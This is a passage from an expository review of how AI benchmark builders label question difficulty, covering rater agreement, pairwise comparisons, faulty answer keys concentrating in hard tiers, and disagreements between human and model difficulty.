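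Kappa also varies widely between collections of questions, from 0.73 for MedQA to 0.11 for MedBullets. It can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly all the questions have the same level. For example, if two raters each put 90 percent of questions at level 5 and the rest at level 4, they will agree on 82 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 84 percent, kappa is only 0.11. This may partly explain the MedBullets figure, because MedBullets consists of long clinical cases that mostly need a lot of reasoning, though the students rated only 20 questions from each collection.

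The nine separate kappas average 0.55, lower than the overall kappa of 0.62. The overall kappa is probably higher because it also includes agreement that comes from students telling the collections apart. MedMCQA questions average about 19 tokens and MedBullets questions about 213, so it is easy to notice that MedBullets questions usually need more steps.

Some studies report raw agreement, which can be high partly by chance. In *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, three annotators labelled the reasoning in 898 reading items. At least two gave the same label for 86 percent of the items, but all three did for only 53 percent. Agreement by at least two annotators is a low bar, because three people choosing easy, medium or hard at random would reach it 78 percent of the time.

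Merging categories has a similar effect. For *EpiQAL* (2026), an epidemiology benchmark, three doctoral students rated 120 questions as poor, acceptable or good on qualities that included reasoning depth. Exact agreement was between 47.5 and 68.8 percent, depending on the part of the benchmark. When the researchers only distinguished acceptable from unacceptable, agreement rose to between 91.5 and 95 percent. But if each rater finds 95 percent of questions acceptable, two raters will agree about 90 percent of the time by chance. These figures may be reassuring about the worst questions, but they don't show that raters can reliably make fine distinctions in reasoning depth.

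### Choosing the harder question

Comparing the difficulty of two questions may be easier than rating one. Someone who thinks every question in a benchmark is easy can still say which of two is harder. Psychologists have used such comparisons since Louis Thurstone described a method for them in 1927. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment in which an old language model, ChatGPT-3.5, ordered questions much more accurately by comparing pairs than by rating them one at a time. The rank correlation with real difficulty was 0.40 for comparisons and 0.18 for ratings.

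The main drawback of comparing questions in pairs is the number of pairs, which is 124,750 for a benchmark of 500 questions. With the Bradley-Terry model, a builder can collect judgments on only a small share of the pairs and still put all the questions on one scale. The model predicts how often people will call question A harder than question B, using the Rasch formula with the difficulty of A in place of a respondent's ability.

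If A is 1 point harder than B, the model predicts that people will choose A as the harder question 73 percent of the time. If B is also 1 point harder than C, it predicts that they will choose A over C 88 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. As with the Rasch model, adding the same number to every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so the scale can't show whether the hardest question is really hard or just the hardest of an easy set. Including a few questions with known pass rates would help settle this.

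Ding and colleagues calculated difficulty scores for Easy2Hard-Bench from language models' answers, then checked the scores by asking people to compare questions. Fifty people each compared ten pairs from each of three datasets, GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande, which gave five votes on each of 100 pairs per dataset. The majority chose the question with the higher score as harder in 94 percent of the GSM8K pairs, 74 percent of the ARC pairs and 73 percent of the Winogrande pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

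A majority vote of five people matches the scores more often than one person would. If people vote independently and all pairs are equally hard to judge, individuals who match the scores 80 percent of the time produce a majority that matches 94 percent of the time. Under the same assumptions, a majority matches 74 percent of the time when individuals match only about 63 percent of the time. A single annotator ordering Winogrande questions might therefore do little better than chance.

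Many participants said they found the ARC and Winogrande pairs hard to rank, but not the GSM8K pairs. Ding and colleagues suggest that people can see how much arithmetic a word problem needs, while a Winogrande question needs only one step of common sense, which leaves little to compare. The published averages imply that when people and the scores disagreed, the two questions' scores were typically about 0.4 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so the disagreements weren't just over near ties.

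The 94 percent figure for GSM8K is probably slightly too high, because Ding and colleagues also used people's judgements to choose which models' results to include. It doesn't show that people were responding to the reasoning either, since a participant who always picked the wordier problem might match the scores quite often.

When difficulty scores disagree with human judgments, the scores may be wrong. In a study for *RankLLM* (2026), 20 people compared the difficulty of 70 pairs of questions, each pair from the same subject. Difficulty scores from a varied set of language models matched the human consensus on 90 percent of pairs, while scores from sets of similarly sized models matched it on only 39 to 64 percent.

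### When wording is supposed to count

People interpret "harder" differently depending on their instructions. In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation*, Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2026) generated English reading tests at eight levels and deliberately made the wording harder. At level 1, a passage has 5 to 10 short sentences of beginners' vocabulary, and the reader only has to match words. At level 8, it has 21 to 30 sentences that average 15 to 20 words, with advanced vocabulary, and the reader has to make inferences across several sentences.

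Three English instructors compared 126 pairs of items from neighbouring levels. They were told to consider the passage's length, grammar and vocabulary, the inferences required and how hard it was to find the relevant information. All three chose the same item as harder in 65.9 percent of pairs, compared with the 25 percent expected if they had chosen at random. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.55. They also wrote down their reasons, often giving more than one.

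| Reason for calling an item harder | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Checking the answer options takes more reasoning or searching | 58% |
| Harder vocabulary in the passage | 51% |
| More complex grammar or structure in the passage | 46% |
| Longer passage | 45% |
| Figurative language or tone | 4% |
| Harder vocabulary in the answer options | 3% |
| Longer answer options | 3% |

These instructions suit a test of English reading, but they would be wrong for PARSE, whose hard questions aren't supposed to depend on difficult wording. If a paper reports only that people agreed with its difficulty labels, readers can't tell whether those people were told to count difficult wording.

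Asking instructors for their reasons doesn't fully separate wording from reasoning either. Hwang and colleagues changed only one feature, such as sentence length, between some neighbouring levels, but the instructors sometimes named features that the researchers hadn't meant to change. This may be because longer sentences tend to have more complex grammar and rarer words. The study also had no results from test-takers, so it shows what instructors expect to be hard, not what students get wrong.

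### A study that could test the separation

Suppose the builder of a benchmark like PARSE claims that its hard questions need more reasoning but are no harder to read. A study could test both parts of the claim like this:

1. Recruit people typical of the benchmark's intended readers. If these are adult Persian speakers in general, the study needs people with and without a university education.
2. Draw 160 questions from each level, with the same mix of question types, and review any suspect answer keys.
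3. Have five people answer each question without seeing its label, in random order. With 480 questions, this takes 40 people who answer 60 questions each.
4. Have other people rate readability, and a third group count the reasoning steps. Hide the labels from both groups and report their ratings for each level separately, with a weighted kappa for the step counts.
5. Write a plainly worded twin of each hard question that needs the same steps, and give it to new people who haven't seen the original.

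With 160 questions per level, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between two levels is about 10 points. If questions' average readability scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the margin on the difference in readability is about 0.13 points on the five-point scale. The builder should decide in advance how large a readability gap would matter, say 0.25 points. If the hard questions score 0.05 points lower than the easy ones, the real gap is probably no more than 0.18, which is below that threshold and so supports the claim. A study with ten questions per level might also find no significant difference, but only because its margin would be about half a point.

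Plainly worded twins of the hard questions would show how much the wording contributes to mistakes. If people get 85 percent of the easy questions right, 50 percent of the hard ones and 75 percent of the twins, the wording accounts for about 25 of the 35 points between easy and hard, so the label "hard" mostly reflects the wording.

The result could depend heavily on who takes part. A benchmark builder who can recruit only university graduates should state this next to the labels, because "no harder to read" would then apply only to graduates.

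## Faulty questions among the hardest items

When benchmark builders rate difficulty by how often answers are marked wrong, faulty questions tend to collect in the hard tier, because a wrong answer key makes even an easy question look hard.

Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are faulty, and nearly everyone fails them. The builder labels the 100 most-failed questions hard. All 30 faulty questions land there, so 3 percent of the benchmark is faulty but 30 percent of the hard tier is. In general,

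faulty share of tier = faulty share of benchmark × share of faulty items in tier ÷ share of all items in tier,

which here is 3% × 100% ÷ 10%. If only 60 percent of the faulty questions landed in the hard tier, 18 percent of it would still be faulty. In GSM8K, only about 1 percent of test questions had errors in their keys, but Cui and colleagues found that these were far harder for models than the rest.

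Faulty questions also build up when builders keep only the questions that current models miss, and their share grows as models improve. Suppose a hard tier has 70 sound questions and 30 faulty ones. If new models solve 50 of the sound questions, 30 of the 50 still unsolved are faulty. Labelling by step count avoids this problem, although a long solution gives the question's writer more chances to make a mistake.

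Measuring the effect requires a benchmark whose faults are already known. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used 50,000 photos from ImageNet, where each label names an object that the photo should show. Other researchers had already relabelled every photo, so Guo could count the wrong labels among the photos that image classifiers got wrong.

| Photos | Share of all photos | Share with a wrong label |
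|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11% |
| Missed by one older classifier | 25% | 28% |
| Missed by all 66 classifiers | 4% | 61% |

About a fifth of the wrongly labelled photos were in the last group, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the correctly labelled ones. In CIFAR-10, a set of small images that are much easier for classifiers, under 1 percent of labels are wrong. Yet 7 of the 13 images left by one strict filter had wrong labels.

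People can remove many of these faulty questions by checking what the filter keeps. ImageNet-A also started from photos that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked out clear pictures of a single object. That may be why an annotator found wrong labels on only 10 percent of the ImageNet-A photos they could judge, about the same share as in ImageNet as a whole.

### CARTE's second review

Almeida Carneiro and colleagues checked the hardest questions in CARTE, their benchmark about the regions of France. Of the 3,173 questions left after earlier filtering, they checked the 190 that were each missed by more than 90 percent of their 32 models. Volunteers researched the answers and rejected 41 questions (22 percent), usually because statistical sources conflicted or several answers were defensible. They confirmed the other 149, which stayed in the benchmark as hard questions. The check was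 therefore worthwhile, but deleting all 190 questions without it would have removed mostly valid ones.

The review may have missed other faulty questions. For a question to fall below the 10 percent cut-off, at most three of the 32 models could match the answer key. If every model guessed at random among the five options, a question would fall below the cut-off only about 9 percent of the time. The cut-off is better at catching questions where most models choose the same wrong option, or where the key is wrong and most models choose the right one.

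### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions, mostly at the limit of what specialists know. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the organisers accepted a question only if leading models failed it. The organisers didn't expect reviewers to check a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The filter therefore made faulty questions more likely to be accepted, and reviewers had little time to find them.

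In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It combined human review with AI analysis and compared the answers with published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. Phan and colleagues replied with their own expert reviews. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a check of physics questions that require several steps of reasoning.

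| Who checked | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | Answer wrong or misleading, judged by published literature | About 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Whole benchmark | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the answer | About 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
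| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions | Answer incorrect or physically impossible | 16% |

Much of the gap between 18 and 29 percent may come from the rule for counting faults. Suppose three experts check a sound question and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it. The question will be counted as faulty 27 percent of the time if one rejection is enough, but only 3 percent of the time if a majority must reject it. But a majority can also outvote the only expert who knows enough to spot a real mistake. Checking against the literature can mislead too, because a correct answer from unpublished laboratory work would look unsupported.

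None of these audits shows how much the filter raised the share of faulty questions, because nobody audited the questions it rejected. But even by the lowest estimate, experts dispute the answer to roughly one question in seven.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026, *HLE-Verified*) later had experts check every question in the benchmark, along with its answer and written solution. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some repairs corrected only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers.

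Models did much better on questions after the experts changed the wording or the answer. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 14 to 52 percent. Small corrections would hardly have helped so much if the questions had been sound but hard. The gain could be somewhat inflated because models also proposed repairs and may have introduced their own mistakes into some answer keys, although experts made the final decisions.

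### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug or a missing feature and changes the project's code, and then a program runs tests the model hasn't seen. Three software engineers checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, this time of the 138 problems that the model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. A problem counted as faulty if its description or tests made it extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable person or model. The engineers found such faults in 59.4 percent of the problems:

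- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too strict. One set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug, but the original programmers had fixed three at once and the tests check all three.
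- The other 5.1 percent had various other faults.

That makes 82 faulty problems, or at least 16 percent of the benchmark, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. The faulty problems had passed the first check by three engineers, who didn't have the results of o3's 64 attempts to guide them.

A model can also pass a faulty problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes. A benchmark builder who computed difficulty labels from GPT-5.2's answers might have labelled that problem easy.

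OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the advice after auditing that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks by examining the instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken.

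Some faults make tasks easier, because the tests check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. By then the best models were passing 80.3 percent of the tasks. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, those models must pass at least a third of the broken ones, even if they solve every sound task. An audit that looks only at failures would miss the broken tasks that models pass.

### Ambiguous wording

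Ambiguity is the extreme case of difficult wording. Take this question:

> Ben and Ana have three pens each. Tom has four more pens than Ben and Ana. How many pens does Tom have?

Tom has seven pens if he has four more than each of them, and ten if he has four more than both together. More reasoning can help a reader find both answers, but even a reader who understands every word and does both sums correctly can't tell which one the writer wanted. The tangled question about Cara is different because a patient reader can eventually work out what it means.

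An ambiguous question appears harder when fewer people share the writer's interpretation. If the answer in the answer key is ten, for example, CARTE's cut-offs would make the question medium if half of a panel answers ten, and hard if only a fifth does.

A builder can look for ambiguous questions by letting a panel of models reason for longer. GPT-5, for example, did far better on Amouyal and colleagues' garden-path sentences at its high reasoning setting. If more reasoning raises accuracy a lot, the question is probably sound. If it doesn't, the question may be ambiguous, or it may require a fact that the models lack.

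A question can leave out information without being faulty. A physics problem that omits the strength of gravity is usually fine, because solvers know which value to use. OpenAI's review agents applied the same idea to SWE-Bench Pro by checking whether a programmer could fill a gap in the instructions from the surrounding code. But conventions can conflict. The answer to "How many natural numbers are less than five?" is four or five, depending on whether zero counts as a natural number. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists convention-dependent answers among the common faults it found in benchmarks.

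It can be hard to judge whether an answer key is wrong, as one of the corrections by Zhai and colleagues shows. The question is about speeding up a language model by having a smaller model propose words, which the main model accepts or rejects. Test-takers must say how often the main model would accept the proposals if the same model did both jobs. The original key was "less than always", because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "always", which is correct in theory. The old answer could still be defended for real computers, so the question's wording may need correcting as well as the key.

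### Telling a hard question from a faulty one

The answers marked wrong can help show whether a question is faulty. If strong solvers agree on an answer other than the key, the key may be wrong. If they split between two answers, the question may be ambiguous. If their answers are all different, the question may be very hard or impossible to answer.

*From Small to Large* (2026) reports 107 medical questions that all twelve models in the study missed. It prints three of them, and for each one the models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. One question refers to a picture that isn't in the dataset, and in another a typing error garbled the option marked as correct. No clinician had checked the questions, so the study recommends reviewing them without assuming that the keys are wrong.

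Solvers who agree on an answer that differs from the key may share a mistake. Everyone in a group can answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball question, but the correct answer is still 5 cents. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), 27 of 48 model attempts at a problem about gravity gave the same wrong value. Replacing the key with the most common answer would have made a correct key wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes three suspicious questions checked by hand, only one of which had independent evidence of a wrong key.

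*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested these clues on a larger scale. It flagged 5,477 of 8,831 questions about images, including those that all 12 models got wrong, those where most answers agreed with each other but not with the answer key, and those where the two most common answers were nearly tied. Five models rated each flagged question, then rated it again after being shown one another's verdicts. People reviewed the questions that at least three models rated as faulty, and confirmed 1,569 of them. Since fewer than three in ten flagged questions were confirmed as faulty, the patterns can help select questions for review but aren't sufficient grounds for removing them.

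Checking only the questions that no model solves would also miss most faults. In the full collection of 23,250 questions, all 12 models missed the same 695, and a manual check found that 27.8 percent of these were faulty. That is about 193 questions, far fewer than the 1,569 faults that Yuan and colleagues confirmed.

A builder can check a suspect question by having at least two experts solve it without seeing the answer key or each other's work. If their answers all match the key, the question is probably sound, no matter how many models missed it. If they agree on a different answer, the key needs correcting unless the question's author can show them where they went wrong.

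If the experts disagree, they should exchange written justifications. If neither can find a mistake in the other's solution, the question is probably ambiguous. Someone who answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball question will usually change their answer after adding up the prices and getting $1.20, but someone who answered seven to the question about Tom's pens has no reason to, because nothing in that solution is wrong.

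The key's written solution can help in the same way, since a reviewer can point to the step that fails. But a bad solution doesn't prove the answer is wrong. In Shao and colleagues' question about the man who delivered packages, the answer was right even though the explanation named the wrong bacterium. Zhai and colleagues therefore didn't automatically reject questions whose only faults were in the written solution.

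A builder can keep unresolved questions out of the hard tier until someone with the right expertise has reviewed them. The remaining questions can still be hard. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet photos that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed and tested 36 other classifiers on them. These classifiers got 22 percent right overall, and 44 percent right on the 444 photos that both sets of relabellers agreed showed only the labelled object.

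## Where human difficulty and model difficulty disagree

Even a question with a sound answer key can be hard for people and easy for models, or the other way round. For example, most people misunderstood the nested sentence about the man, the teacher and the student, while GPT-5 almost always got such sentences right. Benchmark builders therefore have to choose whether to base difficulty labels on people's results or models' results, and that choice can change a question's tier.

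### Students and models on the same exam

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) contains 664 mathematics questions from the 2014 to 2025 editions of the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test, which roughly half a million students take each year. For 339 of the questions, it also includes the share of students who answered incorrectly. These error rates come from Korea's public educational broadcaster, which gathers answers from a large share of the students right after each exam. The agency that runs the exam doesn't release figures for single questions.

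Park and colleagues label a question easy if up to 50 percent of students got it wrong, medium if 51 to 75 percent did, and hard if more did. This gives 148 easy, 113 medium and 78 hard questions. Models also scored lower on the harder tiers. With extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem at length before answering, they averaged 83.0 percent on easy questions, 69.7 percent on medium and 58.6 percent on hard.

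The examiners had also judged each question by deciding whether it was worth three points or four. Park and colleagues compared how well the points and the students' error rates predicted the models' average accuracy on each question. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that each explains.

| Models' answers | Students' error rates | Examiners' points |
|---|---|---|
| Without extended reasoning | 0.27 | 0.15 |
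| With extended reasoning | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Students' results were the better predictor in both cases, but the comparison favours them because an error rate can take any value, while the points take only two. The error rates could also be reduced to two labels, "lower" for the 76 questions with the lowest rates and "higher" for the other 263, to match the numbers of three-point and four-point questions. If models' accuracy falls steadily as students' error rates rise, this would roughly halve their R², to about 0.14 without extended reasoning and 0.09 with it. The examiners' points would then predict accuracy about as well as students' results for models that answer immediately, and less well for models that reason at length.

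The students' error rates also depend on the format of the exam. Of the 339 questions, 203 had five answer options, which Park and colleagues removed before testing the models. If 10 percent of students know the answer to a question and the rest guess, the error rate is 72 percent with five options, which makes the question medium, and about 90 percent without them, which makes it hard. The change of format doesn't explain why models score lower on the harder tiers, though. On the 136 questions that never had options, models with extended reasoning still averaged 85.1 percent on easy questions, 78.1 percent on medium and 58.9 percent on hard.

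Students also have a time limit, 100 minutes for 30 questions, while the models answered each question separately with no time limit. Each of the five very hard questions that Park and colleagues list as examples is number 29 or 30 in its exam. Examiners may well put the hardest questions last, but students also get the last questions wrong when they run out of time.

The length of a question's text helped predict models' accuracy even after accounting for how hard students found the question. Park and colleagues predicted accuracy from five features: students' error rate, points, the exam track or elective subject, text length and whether the question had a figure. With extended reasoning, leaving out the error rate lowered R² from 0.415 to 0.307, and leaving out text length lowered it almost as much, to 0.325. Longer questions may be harder for models to read, but they may also contain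 more conditions to work with, so this isn't clear evidence about wording.

### Does a model fail where students fail?

Two models can have the same score and make their mistakes on very different questions. To study this, Park and colleagues count the questions on which a model's error rate is higher than the students', and see how much that share falls when the model uses extended reasoning. Their measure, *difficulty-aligned reasoning gain*, is

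gain = fall in the share among hard questions − fall in the share among easy questions.

Suppose a model without extended reasoning does worse than students on 80 percent of the hard questions and 90 percent of the easy ones. With extended reasoning, these shares fall to 30 and 60 percent. The share falls by 50 points on hard questions and 30 on easy ones, and the gain is the difference, +20 points.

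Extended reasoning helped GPT-5.1 catch up with students mostly on hard questions (a gain of +18.0), but helped GPT-5 slightly more on easy ones (−4.0). The two models still scored similarly at their highest reasoning settings, at 93.2 and 94.1 percent respectively. Across 22 model families, the correlation between this gain and the final score was only 0.34.

The sign of the gain shows whether extended reasoning helped more on hard or easy questions, but it is easy to misread as showing where the model still fails. For example, models A and B might both do worse than students on every question without extended reasoning. With it, model A still does worse on half of the hard questions but on none of the easy ones, so its gain is 50 − 100, or −50. Model B still does worse on half of the easy questions but on none of the hard ones, so its gain is +50. Model A has the negative gain even though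 its remaining failures are on questions that students also find hard. Park and colleagues read the sign the other way in their opening illustration, which gives +18 for a model that fails where people fail and −4 for one that fails on questions people find easy.

As a more direct test, Park and colleagues also plot each model's error rate on a question against the students' error rate and fit a straight line. A slope of 1 means that the model's error rate rises as fast as the students' does. With extended reasoning, the slope was 0.32 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.14 for GPT-5.1. It was 0.01 for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, but that model scored 99.4 percent and missed only about two of the 339 questions, too few to show whether it fails where students fail. A model that got every question wrong would also have a slope of zero, so the slope is most informative for models with middling scores.

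Individual questions can show the disagreement more clearly than averages. In 2022, 96.4 percent of students missed a question that a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, got right in all five attempts. In 2019, only 37.7 percent of students missed a question that GPT-OSS-120B got right when told to give just the answer, but got wrong in all five attempts when it wrote out a long derivation. Extended reasoning rarely turned a mostly right answer into a mostly wrong one. In the three model families that Park and colleagues counted, this happened on 2.0 to 5.4 percent of the 204 questions that fewer than 60 percent of students missed.

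### Ratings that match people, models or neither

Few benchmarks come with large-scale student results, so most comparisons use someone's rating of how hard each question is. Li and colleagues compared the difficulty levels of their 2,000 mathematics questions, which follow the AoPS scale for contest problems, with the Rasch difficulties they had fitted to 35 models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.34, so when two questions had different levels, the higher-level one was harder for the models only a little over 60 percent of the time. Using plain error rates instead of the Rasch model gave almost the same correlation.

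Li and colleagues conclude that human difficulty and model difficulty differ. They may be right, but the weak correlation could have other causes. They chose the collection because its questions are difficult, and a narrow range of difficulty weakens correlations, as it did with reading difficulty in the finance exam. The levels may not be human judgements either, since Li and colleagues mention that researchers now use language models to assign AoPS ratings.

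Results from people can help rule out bad ratings as the explanation. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) used 360 problems with AoPS ratings of 7, 8 or 9 from the Putnam Competition, a very difficult contest for North American undergraduates. Contestants' scores correlated with the ratings at 0.80, in the expected direction, so the ratings were good for people. But six models did about equally well at all three levels.

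The models included GPT-4o mini and several with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so stronger models might show a different pattern. The scoring may also have contributed, because Putnam contestants have to justify their answers, whereas an automatic judge gave the models credit for reaching the correct answer. A model could therefore do better than contestants on a problem whose answer is easy to guess but hard to prove.

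For *AraLingBench*, Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) had experts write 150 multiple-choice questions about Arabic grammar, spelling, reading and related skills. The difficulty labels come from majority votes among three annotators, who rated each question easy, medium or hard, rather than from contest results or a long-established scale. The median accuracy of 35 models was 58 percent on the easy questions, 50 percent on the medium ones and 54 percent on the hard ones. One model, Qwen3-8B-Base, did best on the hard questions, with 73.1 percent, compared with 58.0 percent on the easy ones and 50.0 percent on the medium ones.

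Only 26 questions are labelled hard, so one question changes a model's score on that tier by almost four points, which is also the difference between the medium and hard medians. Qwen3-8B-Base answered 19 of the 26 hard questions correctly (73%) and 37 of the 74 medium ones (50%). The margin of error on this 23-point gap is about 20 points, and a gap this large is less surprising when it is the most striking among 35 models. Even so, the figures are poor evidence that the hard tier is harder for models than the medium one.

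Zbib and colleagues suggest that the hard questions may use words and constructions that appear often in models' training data. The mix of skills could also matter, because models sometimes scored higher on hard questions about word formation than on medium ones, while their accuracy on sentence structure fell steadily from easy to hard. The mix of skills may also have mattered in IndiaFinBench. Zbib and colleagues have no record of how people answered their questions, so the annotators may have misjudged what is hard for people, in which case the labels are wrong for both people and models.

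### Should labels come from people or from models?

Park and colleagues prefer people's results because they exist before anyone tests a model. If a builder defines "hard" as whatever models get wrong, models will do badly on hard questions by definition, and the labels can't show whether models and people fail on the same questions. Some measures taken from models' answers predicted the models' accuracy better than students' error rates did. The best predictor was how much the models disagreed on a question, with an R² of almost 0.8. But the researchers calculated disagreement and accuracy from the same answers, so some of that relationship is automatic. If every model gets a question right, the models can't disagree about whether it is solvable.

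In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) argue for using models' results to label difficulty. They studied whether training a model on easy questions helps it with hard ones. Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions, and Kordi and colleagues suspected this was partly because most of those studies used human labels.

They fitted a Rasch model to existing answers from more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets, and compared the resulting difficulties with what they call human-based metrics. The number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation with difficulty for models of 0.49 in GSM8K and −0.08 in MATH. Harder questions tended to have longer answers in MATH (0.56) but shorter ones in MMLU-Pro (−0.28). In ARC, a set of school science questions, the school grade and experts' ratings of easy, medium or hard correlated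 only weakly with the models' results.

None of these metrics measures whether people got the questions right. Step counts and answer lengths measure complexity, and they might predict people's mistakes just as badly. The MATH result is also limited because it probably covers only the hardest level. Its dataset has 1,324 questions, exactly the number of level 5 problems in the MATH test set. Step counts could still help to distinguish a level 1 problem from a level 5 one.

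Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset by Rasch difficulty and divided it into ten equal groups. For each group, they trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on that group alone and tested them on the other nine. Training usually helped most on groups of similar difficulty and less on groups further away, where it sometimes made the model worse. In BBH, for instance, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones. In ARC, training on any group made almost no difference.

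The results suggest that model-based difficulty captures something relevant to training, at least in some datasets. They don't show that it works better than human difficulty, because Kordi and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with groups based on people's results. Questions of similar difficulty may also share a topic. If law questions are easy for models and chemistry questions are hard, training on the easiest group would help mainly with law. Some groups were also very small. One dataset has 756 questions, or about 76 per group, and a model may learn little from so few questions, however difficult they are.

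Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, found evidence that seems to point the other way. They used a *linear probe*, a formula that takes the numbers inside a model as it reads a question, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. They chose the weights so that the total predicted the question's difficulty, then tested the formula on new questions. If a probe predicts well, the model contains information related to difficulty, though it may not use that information.

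The questions came from Easy2Hard-Bench. Across 60 models, the best probes had these rank correlations with its difficulty labels:

| Questions | Whose results the labels use | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests | Students | 0.88 |
| Codeforces programming problems | Contestants | 0.81 |
| GSM8K word problems | Models | 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent how hard a question is for humans better than how hard it is for other models. But each dataset has only one kind of label, so the difference could come from the questions rather than the labels. The contest problems range from school competitions to demanding invitational ones, and a probe could predict their difficulty quite well just by recognising which contest a problem resembles. GSM8K problems are much more alike. Their labels also partly reflect human judgement, because Ding and colleagues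 selected the models whose results best matched people's judgements.

The researchers also followed one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while they trained it by rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 64.7 to 76.2 percent at its peak. Probes for the contest difficulties mostly stayed as good or improved, while those for GSM8K got worse in many parts of the model, by up to half. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that human difficulty may be a more stable signal. However, the training problems came from mathematics contests, so they were more like the contest questions than like GSM8K. That similarity could explain the result even if human difficulty is no more stable than model difficulty.

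A fairer test would use questions with both kinds of label, and the 339 Korean exam questions would suit this well. A researcher could train one probe on the students' error rates and another on difficulties fitted to models' answers, then compare the two probes on the same questions. The two sets of labels could also define the groups for a training experiment like the one by Kordi and colleagues.

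Until someone does this, the choice depends mostly on what the label is for. Model-based difficulty is better for choosing questions that separate current models, because a question that many people get wrong may be trivial for every model. Human results are better for comparing models over several years or for claims about whether models reason like people.

### Hard until the next model

Model-based difficulty labels depend on which models are tested, and those models go out of date. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) looked for mathematics problems that small open models couldn't solve. They started with 53,682 problems, removed those with awkward answer formats, and kept a sample that one small model had failed 16 times. To guard against wrong answer keys, they also required at least one of two stronger models to reach the stated answer in two attempts.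 They then gave the small models each remaining problem 1,024 times.

The 11 base models, which developers use as starting points for further training, all failed the same 41 problems in every attempt. But GPT-5, which estimated how hard each problem would be for humans on a ten-point scale, rated none of the 41 above 6.5. Because these ratings are a model's estimates, they are weaker evidence of human difficulty than exam results would be.

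Further training made many of the problems solvable. The base model Qwen3-8B-Base failed 116 problems in the wider set of 181. Qwen3-8B, a version of the same size that had also trained on long solutions written by a stronger model, solved 66 percent of those 116 at least once in 1,024 attempts. A label of "unsolvable for models of this size", based only on the base model's failures, would have been wrong for the problems Qwen3-8B solved.

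ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while frontier models scored under 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*.

A builder using models' results at that time would have labelled almost all the environments hard, although people could solve every one. Such labels apply only to the models tested, so they need a date, a list of the models and a description of the setup.

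Human results can go out of date too, for instance when schools drop a topic or a question becomes famous, but people's abilities usually change much more slowly than models' do.

### What a disagreement can mean

If 85 percent of students solve a question but only 20 percent of a panel of models do, the builder should first read some of the models' answers, because the scoring may be wrong. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that common scoring programs could reject the answer "C" when the key was "C)1000". A wrong key is less likely if the students were scored with the same one, but the builder may have miscopied or mistranslated the question.

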